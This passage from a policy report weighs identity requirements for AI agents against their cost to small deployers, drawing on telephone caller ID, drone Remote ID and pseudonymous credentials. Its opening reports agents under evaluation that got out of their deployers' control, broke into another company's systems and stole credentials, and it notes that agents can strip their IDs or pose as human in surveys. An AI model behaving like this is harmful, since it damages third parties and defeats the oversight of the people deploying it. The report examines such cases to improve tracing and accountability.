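Hugging Face staff used a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions to reconstruct what had happened, but on 16 July they still didn't know who was behind it. The two companies' records had to be matched to find out. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the theft. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

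The usual kind of agent ID probably wouldn't have helped. The software around an agent attaches an ID to requests sent through an approved route, and OpenAI had not approved these agents for open internet access. An agent that gets around its deployer's controls can also leave out its ID. Hugging Face would then have received only an unsigned request.

A contact register might have helped somewhat more. If Hugging Face's staff had noticed the server name early, they could have looked up a security contact at OpenAI instead of waiting for OpenAI to find the connection. It is unclear from the published accounts when they noticed it. They would hardly have needed a new register to find OpenAI, though they might have needed one to find an unknown firm.

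The longest delay was inside OpenAI, which asked Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July without realising that its own agents had caused it. Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026), called this a failure of "monitoring, attribution, and disclosure". A duty to log agents' actions and search the logs after a suspicious incident would have addressed that failure more directly than an ID.

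Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, so attribution wasn't necessary to protect its systems. But OpenAI stopped the evaluation only after the alert on 19 July, and could have acted about three days earlier if it had known on the 16th. Attribution also gave Hugging Face a party to hold responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent but expected the incident to raise questions about liability.

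The incident is also an argument for keeping self-hosting practical. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

Like OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute is a reputable organisation that lost control of agents during a test. *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions by two models it was evaluating, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Some affected real people and organisations, though the institute knew of no harm. It disclosed the problem itself. Deployers like these don't need to be deterred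 from attacking strangers, but victims need to be able to reach them quickly.

### Who evades identification

Attackers can avoid an identity check by running a model themselves or by using someone else's account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described both methods in November 2026, when it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software, combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones.

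Resold access can make hosted agents harder to trace. If a criminal buys access from a reseller, the AI company's records may lead to the reseller or to the owner of a stolen account instead of the criminal. The company can still close the account and perhaps look for similar behaviour elsewhere, which nobody can do when the model runs on the criminal's own computer. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones, and that underground markets sell models with their safeguards removed. Attackers are therefore giving up less capability by avoiding monitored services.

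None of these reports estimates what share of harmful agents are self-hosted. Even counting AI-assisted attacks is difficult. The security company Sophos writes in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that AI assistance often leaves no sign in a victim's records. A victim who can't tell that an agent was involved has no reason to look for its ID.

The NCSC found that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly every attack it had seen, and that current tools are easy to detect. For this kind of attack, a wholesaler would probably gain more by fixing its passwords and software than by demanding IDs from its customers' agents.

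#### Agents that answer surveys

Online surveys pay people small sums for their answers, so they attract people who want an agent to do the work. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine agents each complete the same survey 40 times. Three of the agents combined an open-weight model with open-source browser software and ran on a single computer with a gaming graphics card.

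Once someone had bought the computer, the three open agents cost only electricity to run. ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet cost about $0.50 per survey, and Manus, another commercial agent, cost $1.81. Human participants had received £0.75 for the same survey, so someone using Manus would have lost money, while someone using an open agent could have made a profit on almost any payment.

Cloudflare's detection service caught none of the nine agents. Google's reCAPTCHA caught two commercial agents every time, but caught the three open agents in only 8% to 30% of runs. However, the open agents always followed one instruction that was hidden from human readers, and their written answers differed more from people's than the commercial agents' did.

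None of the open agents admitted to using AI when asked in the survey. But the researchers had told all nine agents to identify as human, and most of the commercial agents also rarely or never admitted it, so this doesn't show that open models are less honest. The study does show that someone who wants to hide an agent can now do so cheaply on their own hardware.

Rilla and colleagues suggest that survey platforms could verify identities and accounts more strictly. That could stop one person from opening 500 accounts, but it wouldn't stop someone with a single verified account from using an agent to answer each survey, so researchers would still have to examine the answers.

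#### Many agents per person

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how much difference a limit on agents per person could make. In February 2026, the security company Wiz disclosed that the site's database was exposed and reported that about 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was really AI.

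Moltbook had no identity rule, so the 17,000 people behind its 1.5 million agents weren't evading one. But if the site had counted each agent as a separate voice, they could have looked like 1.5 million people. Linking each agent to one real person would correct this, even if the person's name stayed secret. A signature from a web domain would not, because one person can buy many domains or use one domain to sign for many agents.

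### Authenticated caller ID in the United States

Telephone calls are the best measured case of compulsory sender identification. American telephone companies have had to authenticate callers' numbers since 2021. Because fraudsters often make a call appear to come from a local number or a bank, a 2019 law led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to require a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN.

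The caller's telephone company signs a statement about the number, and the receiving company checks it. The statement has three possible levels. The table shows how often carriers received each level, and how many of those calls were robocalls (automated or prerecorded calls), according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

| Level | What the signing company claims | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
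| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | It knows the customer, who is entitled to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.0% | 7.8% |

TransNexus sells call-authentication software and collects its figures from hundreds of carriers. It puts the total share of signed calls at 54.8%, although the three levels add up to only 47.5%. On either figure, about half of calls arrived unsigned more than five years after the mandate began.

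#### Signed robocalls

A high level is some evidence that a call is wanted. Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, but half that share of calls with level A. The figures also imply that at least four in ten robocalls were signed, and about one in six had level A. Some of these were lawful, such as pharmacy reminders, so the figures can't be used to work out how many illegal calls companies signed.

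Telephone companies themselves choose the level they give each call they sign, and the least reliable companies have little reason to choose a low one. The ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed. All signers together gave it to between 62% and 71%, depending on which total is right. A receiving company therefore learns more from who signed a call than from the level the signer chose.

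The total number of robocalls hasn't fallen much either. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a monthly total close to the company's 2021 average of roughly 4.2 billion. The mandate didn't end the problem, though the total might have grown without it, since automated calling has become cheaper.

#### Tracing calls

A phone call may pass through several companies. In a traceback, investigators start with the company that delivered the call and ask each company where it got it, until they reach the source. A signature can shorten this search because it identifies the company that signed the call near its origin.

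Call signatures are often lost in transit because older telephone networks can't carry them. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some signers deliberately sent calls through these networks to hide their role. A company can therefore sign its calls, as the rule requires, and still be hard to trace.

The FCC can punish companies that don't cooperate with tracebacks. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that companies must answer a traceback request within 24 hours. After eight companies ignored several requests, the FCC gave every other company two days from 13 November to stop accepting their calls. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reports that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies from its database since January 2025. It removed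 most of them in August 2025 for faulty paperwork, so the total isn't a count of proven offenders.

Under this approach, the FCC can put pressure on the company that serves the callers without finding each one, which gives the company a reason to check its customers. But the penalty also cuts off any honest customers of that company, and a determined fraudster can look for another carrier or start one.

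#### Small telephone companies

The FCC required large phone companies to start signing calls by the end of June 2021 but originally gave those with 100,000 lines or fewer until June 2023. It later shortened this extension by a year for small companies without their own network lines, because some of them were sending a large and growing number of illegal robocalls. The original extension was based only on size, so it had covered some of the companies where signing was most needed.

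Companies with older networks received a separate extension for the parts of those networks that can't carry signatures. TNS (2026), a company that sells robocall protection, found that the largest carriers signed 85% of the calls between them in 2025, while smaller carriers signed 17.5% of theirs. TNS attributes the gap to smaller carriers replacing old equipment more slowly, and says the gap lets fraudsters hide their calls among these carriers' traffic.

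The main burden for a small rural carrier is replacing switches and arranging new connections. This work costs far more than the $100 yearly fee for the FCC's database, and the carrier has fewer customers to share the bill. Deployers who host their own agents have an easier task, because a web request can carry a signature without any change to the network.

Small telephone companies have also lost a cheap way to comply. Some used to have another company sign their calls with that company's certificate, much as Browserbase signs for its customers. Since September 2025, the FCC has required each company that must sign calls to use its own certificate, although a contractor can still do the technical work. This makes the responsible company easier to find. A similar rule for agents would improve traceability, but it would stop deployers from renting an identity from a host.

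### When identification creates false confidence

A fraudster can send authenticated spam or get a valid certificate for a fake bank, so an identity check does harm if people mistake it for a check of honesty. Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. He didn't find this problem with the Better Business Bureau's stricter programme, which suggests that TRUSTe's poor checking was to blame.

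Telephone companies face a similar problem. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), a summary from the mobile industry's trade association, describes less assurance that calls with level A attestation are legitimate. A consumer who trusts a "verified" label may be easier to deceive than one who distrusts every unknown caller.

Identifying agents can reduce fraud without reducing losses if it makes sellers overconfident. Suppose 5% of orders from unidentified agents are fraudulent, and a wholesaler limits each of these orders to $400. The average loss is at most $20 an order. If only 1% of orders from identified agents are fraudulent, but the wholesaler raises their limit to $2,000, the average loss can again be $20. The wholesaler is then no safer, though it may still profit from the larger orders.

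### The privacy cost

People will use agents to look up illnesses, contact lawyers and read about politics. If every request can be traced to a named person, the websites, the identity issuer and anyone who can obtain their records could learn a lot about that person, especially if the person runs their own agent.

Keeping names in a private register reduces the personal information websites receive, but the register becomes a valuable target for thieves and governments. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities before they could post. According to its communications regulator, the share of abusive comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0%. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular websites owned by one company. The identity rule was one reason Korean websites held so much personal data.

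South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the country's real-name rule for online comments in 2012. It found that the rule had not clearly reduced illegal posts and had driven users to foreign websites, which put Korean ones at a disadvantage. Agents that make purchases are a different case, because a shop usually needs to know its customer anyway. Agents that only read public pages are closer to the Korean case, and the argument for requiring them to identify themselves is weak.

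Privacy rules can limit these costs by restricting who sees the name, how long the records are kept and what the authorities need before they can request them. But an identity that nobody can recover would provide no compensation and little deterrence, so achieving those aims requires some loss of privacy.

### Which harms a mandate would reach

An identity mandate would work best against harm that the deployer didn't intend and would want to stop. The added benefit would depend on whether the victim already knew who the deployer was.

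| Harm | How far a mandate would help |
| --- | --- |
| A customer's agent places mistaken orders | A little, because the shop usually knows the customer already |
| A faulty agent floods a stranger's website | A lot, if the identity leads to someone who can stop the agent |
| A careless deployer causes a loss it can't pay for | The victim can find the deployer, but needs a bond or insurance to recover the money |
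| One person opens thousands of accounts | A lot, if getting another identity is difficult; very little if a new domain is enough |
| An agent gets out of its deployer's control | Not much, unless the deployer keeps logs and responds to reports |
| A criminal or hostile state attacks on purpose | Very little, because the attacker can hide or use someone else's identity |

Access to open-weight models limits what a mandate can do in the last case. A service can refuse an unidentified agent, but a criminal who has downloaded a model can still use it to search for weaknesses or write fraudulent messages. The lamp firm, by contrast, would lose its evening orders if it couldn't get an accepted identity.

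The case for requiring a reachable contact is therefore much stronger than the case for requiring a public legal name or approval of the model. A contact would speed up the response to honest mistakes at little cost to small deployers. Requiring a verified name is easier to justify where an agent can cause large losses or one person could profit from having many accounts. None of the evidence on deliberate attacks suggests that requiring approval of the lamp firm's model would stop the attackers the NCSC describes.

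## Which designs keep traceability without shutting out independent deployers?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has already written an identity rule that covers home-built drones. It wanted to be able to trace any drone to its owner, but a rule that only manufacturers could satisfy would have grounded home-built drones. Its Remote ID rule therefore gives their builders other ways to comply.

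### Remote ID for home-built drones

A drone with Remote ID broadcasts its identification number, its position and the position of its pilot or take-off point over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report from Congress's audit agency, notes that the FAA calls this a digital licence plate. Anyone nearby with the right app can read the number, but only the FAA and agencies it authorises can look up the owner's name.

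RotatePilot's *FAA Remote ID Compliance Now Mandatory for All Part 107 Operators* (2026), a summary for pilots, lists three ways to comply with the Remote ID rule. A pilot can buy a drone with Remote ID built in, add a broadcast module to one without it, or fly at a recognised site where drones don't need it. Recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt. Simple modules have sold for well under $100, and a hobbyist can move one module between several drones. A pilot who uses a module must keep the drone in sight, and only recognised flying organisations and schools can apply for a site. Home builders can therefore comply without a manufacturer to vouch for them, if they accept these limits.

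Compliance with Remote ID has been poor. The FAA was lenient at first with pilots who couldn't comply, partly because modules were hard to find, but that policy ended on 16 March 2024 (FAA, 2024). *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice and colleagues, 2025) examined signals from Remote ID receivers around the United States. According to *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025), the study found that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. These shares are presumably estimates, because receivers can't detect drones that aren't broadcasting. The receivers were reliable only within about a mile.

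Few owners have used modules, at least in one part of the market. In December 2025, Rupprecht Law, a drone law firm, checked 7,459 registrations in one of the FAA's two registries, all for drones from four manufacturers. About 4,630 of the drones appeared to lack built-in Remote ID, and only 18 of their owners had registered a module. These were factory-built drones, so the count doesn't show how home builders behave. The firm thinks many owners assumed that the manufacturer had dealt with Remote ID. Deployers may make the same assumption about agent software, so programs such as OpenClaw should create a key and sign requests by default.

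The FAA has concentrated its enforcement on dangerous flights. It reports fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for violations in 18 operations between 2023 and 2025. Its examples include flying near a wildfire, over a music festival and close to the Super Bowl. In January 2026 the agency made legal action mandatory for flights that endanger the public, break airspace restrictions or further another crime (FAA, 2026). That list does not include a missing Remote ID signal by itself.

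Pilots had to buy Remote ID equipment well before most police officers could use the information it sent. GAO found in 2024 that state and local forces knew little about Remote ID. By January 2026, the FAA had built a tool for looking up registrations, but the Department of Homeland Security had still not confirmed that its own app for police was ready. A government that requires agents to carry a contact address should first make sure that website owners can find and use it when they have a problem.

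A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in July 2022. Tyler Brennan, who owns a shop for drone racers, had argued that constant location tracking amounted to a warrantless search. The court disagreed because people generally can't expect privacy for a drone they fly in the open, but it left room for later challenges to particular uses of the data. Its reasoning would be harder to apply to an agent that looks up its owner's symptoms, since people don't do that in public view.

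### One issuer or many

If the lamp firm can choose among several issuers, it can leave one that raises its prices or rejects the application. But the least careful issuer can undermine the others, as with website certificates. A single public issuer could apply the same checks to everyone and notice when someone applied twice, but a deployer it turned down would have nowhere else to apply.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system is a compromise in which many sellers follow one set of rules. An LEI is a 20-character code that identifies an organisation in a public database. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system under the supervision of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. Its newer verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a digital credential that lets an organisation prove its identity online. GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* lists nine issuers, most of them in Asia.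 GLEIF's *vLEI Issuer Qualification Program Manual* (2026) allows any organisation in the world except a sole proprietorship to apply to become an issuer.

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes extending the vLEI to agents. The lamp firm would obtain one credential for itself and another for one of its owners. The owner would then sign a delegation credential, which GLEIF calls a mandate, for the agent. A wholesaler could follow the signatures from the agent to the owner to the firm, and check that none of the credentials had been cancelled. The standard for the agent's mandate isn't finished yet.

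An ordinary LEI is cheap. LEI Registrar's *LEI Pricing for U.S. Companies* advertises one for $75 a year, or $250 for five years, and GS1 (2026) charges €40 to €59 before tax for a one-year renewal, depending on the country. The vLEI costs extra, and each issuer sets its own fees. A two-person company can apply, but a private individual can't get an LEI, so this route excludes hobbyists. If services accepted only vLEIs, competition among issuers wouldn't help hobbyists, because no issuer could serve them.

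### Identifying the deployer or certifying the model

A rule that identifies the deployer lets the lamp firm retrain or replace its model overnight. Kech (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, argues that services should identify the organisation first, because methods of identifying models aren't yet in production and wouldn't show who is accountable anyway. Kech runs GLEIF, which promotes organisational identity, but the argument is sound. GLEIF also says nobody has yet solved the problem of proving, at the moment an agent acts, that it is running the configuration its owner authorised.

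If the wholesaler knows only the lamp firm's name, it can't tell whether tonight's order came from a version of Qwen with a known security fault. It might reasonably want that warning, and this is the best argument for requiring information about models.

A recall list could meet much of this need without an approved list. Regulators or researchers would publish the versions with known serious faults, and deployers would promise not to use them until they had applied a fix. The lamp firm's retrained model would be acceptable without the prior examination that certification requires, unless someone found a problem. The wholesaler couldn't check the promise directly, but it could hold the firm liable for breaking it. A recall list wouldn't cover undiscovered faults. Certification might catch some of them, but it would cost much more.

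### Free automatic issue or paid review

Besides handing out keys, an automatic issuer could send a test message to the deployer's emergency address every month and suspend the key if nobody replied within a few days. This would cost almost nothing per deployer, and a wholesaler would know that a warning about 20,000 sockets was likely to reach somebody.

But a fraudster can answer test messages too, so the key has the same weakness as a cheap domain name. If free credentials don't help services avoid losses, services will ignore them and go back to admitting only well-known companies.

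Deployers could instead start with a free key and pay for further checks only when a service has a reason to want them. KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), an open specification for agent identity, has levels that work this way. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, the identity-checking company Vouched donated the specification in March 2026, and several organisations are now developing it together.

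| KYA-OS level | What it involves |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Existing kinds of login and identity token |
| 2 | Cryptographic identifiers, signed delegation credentials and a way to cancel them |
| 3 | Management of identities throughout their life, permanent audit records and full support on both sides |

Anyone can write software that follows an open specification, so the lamp firm could probably reach level 1 with free tools, and level 2 once someone had packaged the code. If a wholesaler wants to know who the firm's owners are, somebody still has to check, and companies such as Vouched charge for that. Level 3 is meant for large enterprises. The risk for small deployers is that cautious services will require it for everything, even a stock check, because they lose nothing by asking for more.

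### All actions or only high-stakes ones

If only orders above, say, $500 required a verified identity, the lamp firm's agent could do most of its work with a free key or no key. Chan and colleagues would also focus requirements on large payments and contact with people.

There is also a technical reason to exempt small actions. GLEIF estimates that a computer can check a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has saved copies of the keys and cancellation records, but may need several seconds if it has to fetch them. Saved copies can miss a recent cancellation, so a wholesaler could sensibly use them for a stock check but fetch fresh ones before shipping $2,000 of goods. On one network for payments by agents, the average payment in May 2026 was about $0.39. GLEIF warns that if agents made billions of such payments a day, checking four credentials each time could cost as much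 as the payments themselves.

A fraudster could stay under a threshold by splitting a $2,000 order into 20 orders of $100, and a spammer can do harm by sending many messages that are each trivial. The threshold should therefore apply to the day's total for an account, card or delivery address. This works reasonably well for purchases, because the goods have to be delivered somewhere, but badly for messages if the sender can open a new account for each one.

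### Refusing unidentified agents or limiting them

Chan and colleagues suggest slowing down an agent without an ID instead of turning it away. A limit of 60 pages an hour would hardly affect the lamp firm, but it would seriously hinder someone trying to copy an entire catalogue. They could still get around the limit by posing as 500 different visitors.

A site can protect its server by setting one combined limit for all unidentified agents, for example 10,000 pages an hour. But an attacker can use up the whole allowance and leave honest unidentified agents waiting. Identified agents could have their own allowance, which would give deployers a good reason to identify themselves without requiring it for entry.

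A spending limit wouldn't make unknown agents worth serving if fraud already makes their orders unprofitable. Cutting the maximum order from $400 to $100 would reduce the wholesaler's gains and losses alike by three-quarters, so it would still lose money on these customers overall, but more slowly. To profit from them, it would have to remove the risk, for example by asking for payment in advance by a method the buyer can't reverse. The lamp firm could accept that for a first order, though it would give up the convenience of a monthly invoice.

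### Public names or pseudonyms that a court can open

The lamp firm has little reason to hide its name from a wholesaler that delivers to its door. A hobbyist may have good reasons to hide theirs from most websites. Cryptographers have long known how to give a person a different pseudonym on each site and still let a court find out who they are. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical scheme in 2001. A version for agents could work like this:

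1. The hobbyist proves their identity to an issuer, such as their bank. The bank checks that it hasn't already given them a credential.
2. The hobbyist's software picks a long secret number. The bank signs a credential that contains this secret and a customer number, using a method that keeps the secret hidden from the bank.
3. When the agent visits a shop, it combines the secret with the shop's web address to make a pseudonym. The function F is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.

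```
pseudonym = F(secret, "shop.example")
```

4. The agent sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the shop that the bank signed a credential containing the right secret, without revealing the secret or the credential.
5. The agent encrypts the customer number so that only a court office can read it, and proves that it encrypted the right one. The shop stores the result.
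6. If the agent causes serious harm, the shop takes the encrypted number to court. If the court agrees, its office decrypts the number and the bank supplies the name.

The shop sees the same pseudonym at every visit, so it can build a record of the hobbyist's behaviour or block them. A second shop sees a different pseudonym, and the shops can't tell from the pseudonyms that they share a customer. The bank can't recognise either pseudonym, because it never saw the secret. A drone's identification number, by contrast, usually stays the same from flight to flight, so anyone who records it can link the flights.

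Services would respond to abuse more slowly and lose the ability to warn each other. A court order might take weeks, which is too slow when an agent is flooding a website. The agent should also give each service a different forwarding address, so that the service can reach the agent's owner immediately. If one service blocks the agent for fraud, the others won't know until the bank cancels the credential.

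The most serious objection is that somebody can always find out who is behind the pseudonym. A government that wanted to find its critics could order the court office to cooperate, or widen the list of offences that justify revealing a name. Splitting the decryption key between two independent bodies would make this harder, though perhaps not in a country where the government controls both.

### One person with many identities

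Many safeguards fail against a Sybil attack, in which one person appears to be hundreds. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. Each of their agents can then pass an ordinary signature check. Fingerprinting the model wouldn't show how many people are behind the agents, because thousands of unrelated, honest people may run identical copies of Qwen.

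Under a limit of 60 pages an hour per key, someone with 500 free keys can load 30,000 pages an hour. If each key required a separate bank check, that person would have to borrow, buy or steal keys from 499 other people. People could still lend their keys, but Chan and colleagues point out that they may hesitate to lend an ID if the borrower can damage its reputation.

The pseudonyms described above solve part of the problem, because each credential produces only one pseudonym per site. But this works only if each person has just one credential. If ten issuers don't compare customer records, one person could get a credential from each and load 600 pages an hour. Issuers could share a list to catch duplicates, but that would create the kind of central database that pseudonyms are supposed to avoid.

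For most purposes it would be better to tolerate a few duplicate identities. A shop that can handle one customer loading 60 pages an hour can probably handle the same customer loading 600, while an online vote or a paid survey might need a stricter check. A sensible rule would also set limits per person rather than per agent. A hobbyist who runs one agent for shopping and another for bills could use one identity for both, with a single shared limit.

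### Exemptions by size

The exemption for drones under 250 grams makes sense because a light drone does less damage when it hits someone, and an owner can check the weight on a kitchen scale. A deployer's number of employees or customers is a much poorer guide to risk. A single person can run an agent that sends a million messages, and some small American telephone companies that were given extra time to adopt call authentication sent large numbers of illegal calls.

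A size exemption is also difficult to enforce without identities. A large spammer could divide its work among 500 agents, each small enough to qualify, and a service would have to know who ran them to notice the split. The closest equivalent of a drone's weight is probably what an agent can do. An agent with a prepaid card holding $200 and no ability to send messages can't do much harm to strangers, whoever runs it. A payment company could confirm the card's limit without knowing anything about the model.

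Regulators can also exempt small deployers from only the expensive duties. The lamp firm would still provide a key and an emergency contact, but it wouldn't pay for an audit or file yearly reports. Larger deployers may object that a victim loses the same amount whether the agent belonged to a small firm or a large one. That is a fair objection to exempting small firms from liability, but a weaker one to exempting them from paperwork, particularly if the paperwork does little to prevent the loss.

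### Duties to give reasons and hear appeals

The lamp firm can fix an expired signature in five minutes if the wholesaler's website reports the problem. Without an explanation, the owners might spend a week testing the model. A short list of standard codes would cover most cases: invalid signature, issuer not accepted, too many requests, identity required for this action, blocked after a complaint. Software could send these codes automatically, so even a small wholesaler could afford to provide them.

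Detailed reasons for a refusal can help attackers. If a site explained which mouse movements had revealed an agent, the attacker's next agent would avoid them. Services should be able to keep detection methods secret while still disclosing the general ground for a refusal. Pattison and colleagues would also require evidence for that ground. A platform could point to past incidents, audits or safety tests showing a credible way for that type of agent to cause harm, but not to speculation. They accept that some places, such as support groups, may want to keep agents out altogether.

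Appeals cost more, because a person has to read them. A wholesaler with three employees shouldn't have to run an appeals process, since a firm it blocks can buy its sockets elsewhere. The largest platforms should have to, and so should the companies whose traffic filters protect thousands of sites, because one mistaken score from them can shut a deployer out of many places at once. An appeal also needs a deadline, which the June draft of S. 5051 lacks. If the filter company had to restore limited access after ten working days without a decision, it could no longer keep a deployer out by delaying. Some harmful agents would also get back in for a while, though only at a low rate.

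These duties should also cover agents without certificates. Otherwise, under a scheme like Zhang and Xu's certified delegation, deployers who can't afford a certificate would have no right to an explanation.

### Three regimes for two deployers

These choices are made in combination, so this section looks at how three complete designs would affect the lamp firm and the hobbyist. The hobbyist runs one unmodified open-weight model at home and uses it for shopping and bills.

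Under the first regime, an automatic service issues a free key to anyone with a working emergency contact. Websites must give agents with a key low-rate access and explain any refusal. Under the second, each deployer registers once, for free, with a public agency, gives a name and address, and declares that it follows the rules. Large platforms must admit registered agents while the agency reviews the registration. Websites see a registration number, and a court can obtain the name. The third regime requires a certificate for each model version and a flat $75,000 bond.

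The yearly costs use the earlier illustrative prices of $20,000 per certificate (six for the lamp firm, one for the hobbyist) and $7,500 for the bond. The certification waiting times are guesses.

| Regime | Deployer | Yearly cost | Waiting time | Access | Traceability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free key | Lamp firm | $0–15 | Same day | Browsing and small orders at once; larger orders as its record grows | Working contact, plus the company's name if it chooses to give it |
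| Free key | Hobbyist | $0 | Same day | Browsing and small orders | Working contact only |
| Registry | Lamp firm | $0, plus a few hours' work | Days | Large platforms; wholesalers can still refuse | Declared name and address |
| Registry | Hobbyist | $0, plus a few hours' work | Days | Large platforms | Declared name and address, which websites don't see |
| Certificate and bond | Lamp firm | $127,500 | Months, and again after each retraining | Wide in principle; none in practice | Legal name, model version and money for victims |
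| Certificate and bond | Hobbyist | $27,500 | Months | None in practice | The same, if they could pay |

The free key is the easiest to get and to abuse. It would help a website owner stop a runaway agent, but a fraudster could collect hundreds of keys, and a victim seeking compensation might have only an email address to identify the person responsible. It suits browsing and prepaid orders better than purchases on credit.

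The registry gives victims a name that nobody has checked. Penalties for false declarations would deter the lamp firm, which has an address and a business to lose, far more than a criminal who invents an address and a business. The waiting time would rise from days to six months if the agency finished its review before granting access and took as long as the draft of S. 5051 allows.

Certification with a bond gives a wholesaler the most information and the best chance of recovering its money, but it would cost the lamp firm about $349 an evening. The firm could avoid the certificates by running a published version of Qwen that someone else had certified, but it would lose its own model's knowledge of its parts and still owe $7,500 for the bond. Scaling the bond to what the agent can spend would cut that to about $2,400, which is what the hosted agent costs per year at $200 a month. The owners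 might then reasonably keep their own agent, if a surety would accept them without collateral they don't have.

The first regime becomes much more useful if a service can ask for a checked identity before taking a real risk. The lamp firm might pay $75 for an LEI, plus an issuer's fee for the vLEI, and a wholesaler could then confirm which company it was dealing with before shipping on credit. The hobbyist could not get an LEI, so they would need a bank or government to offer the pseudonymous credential described above.
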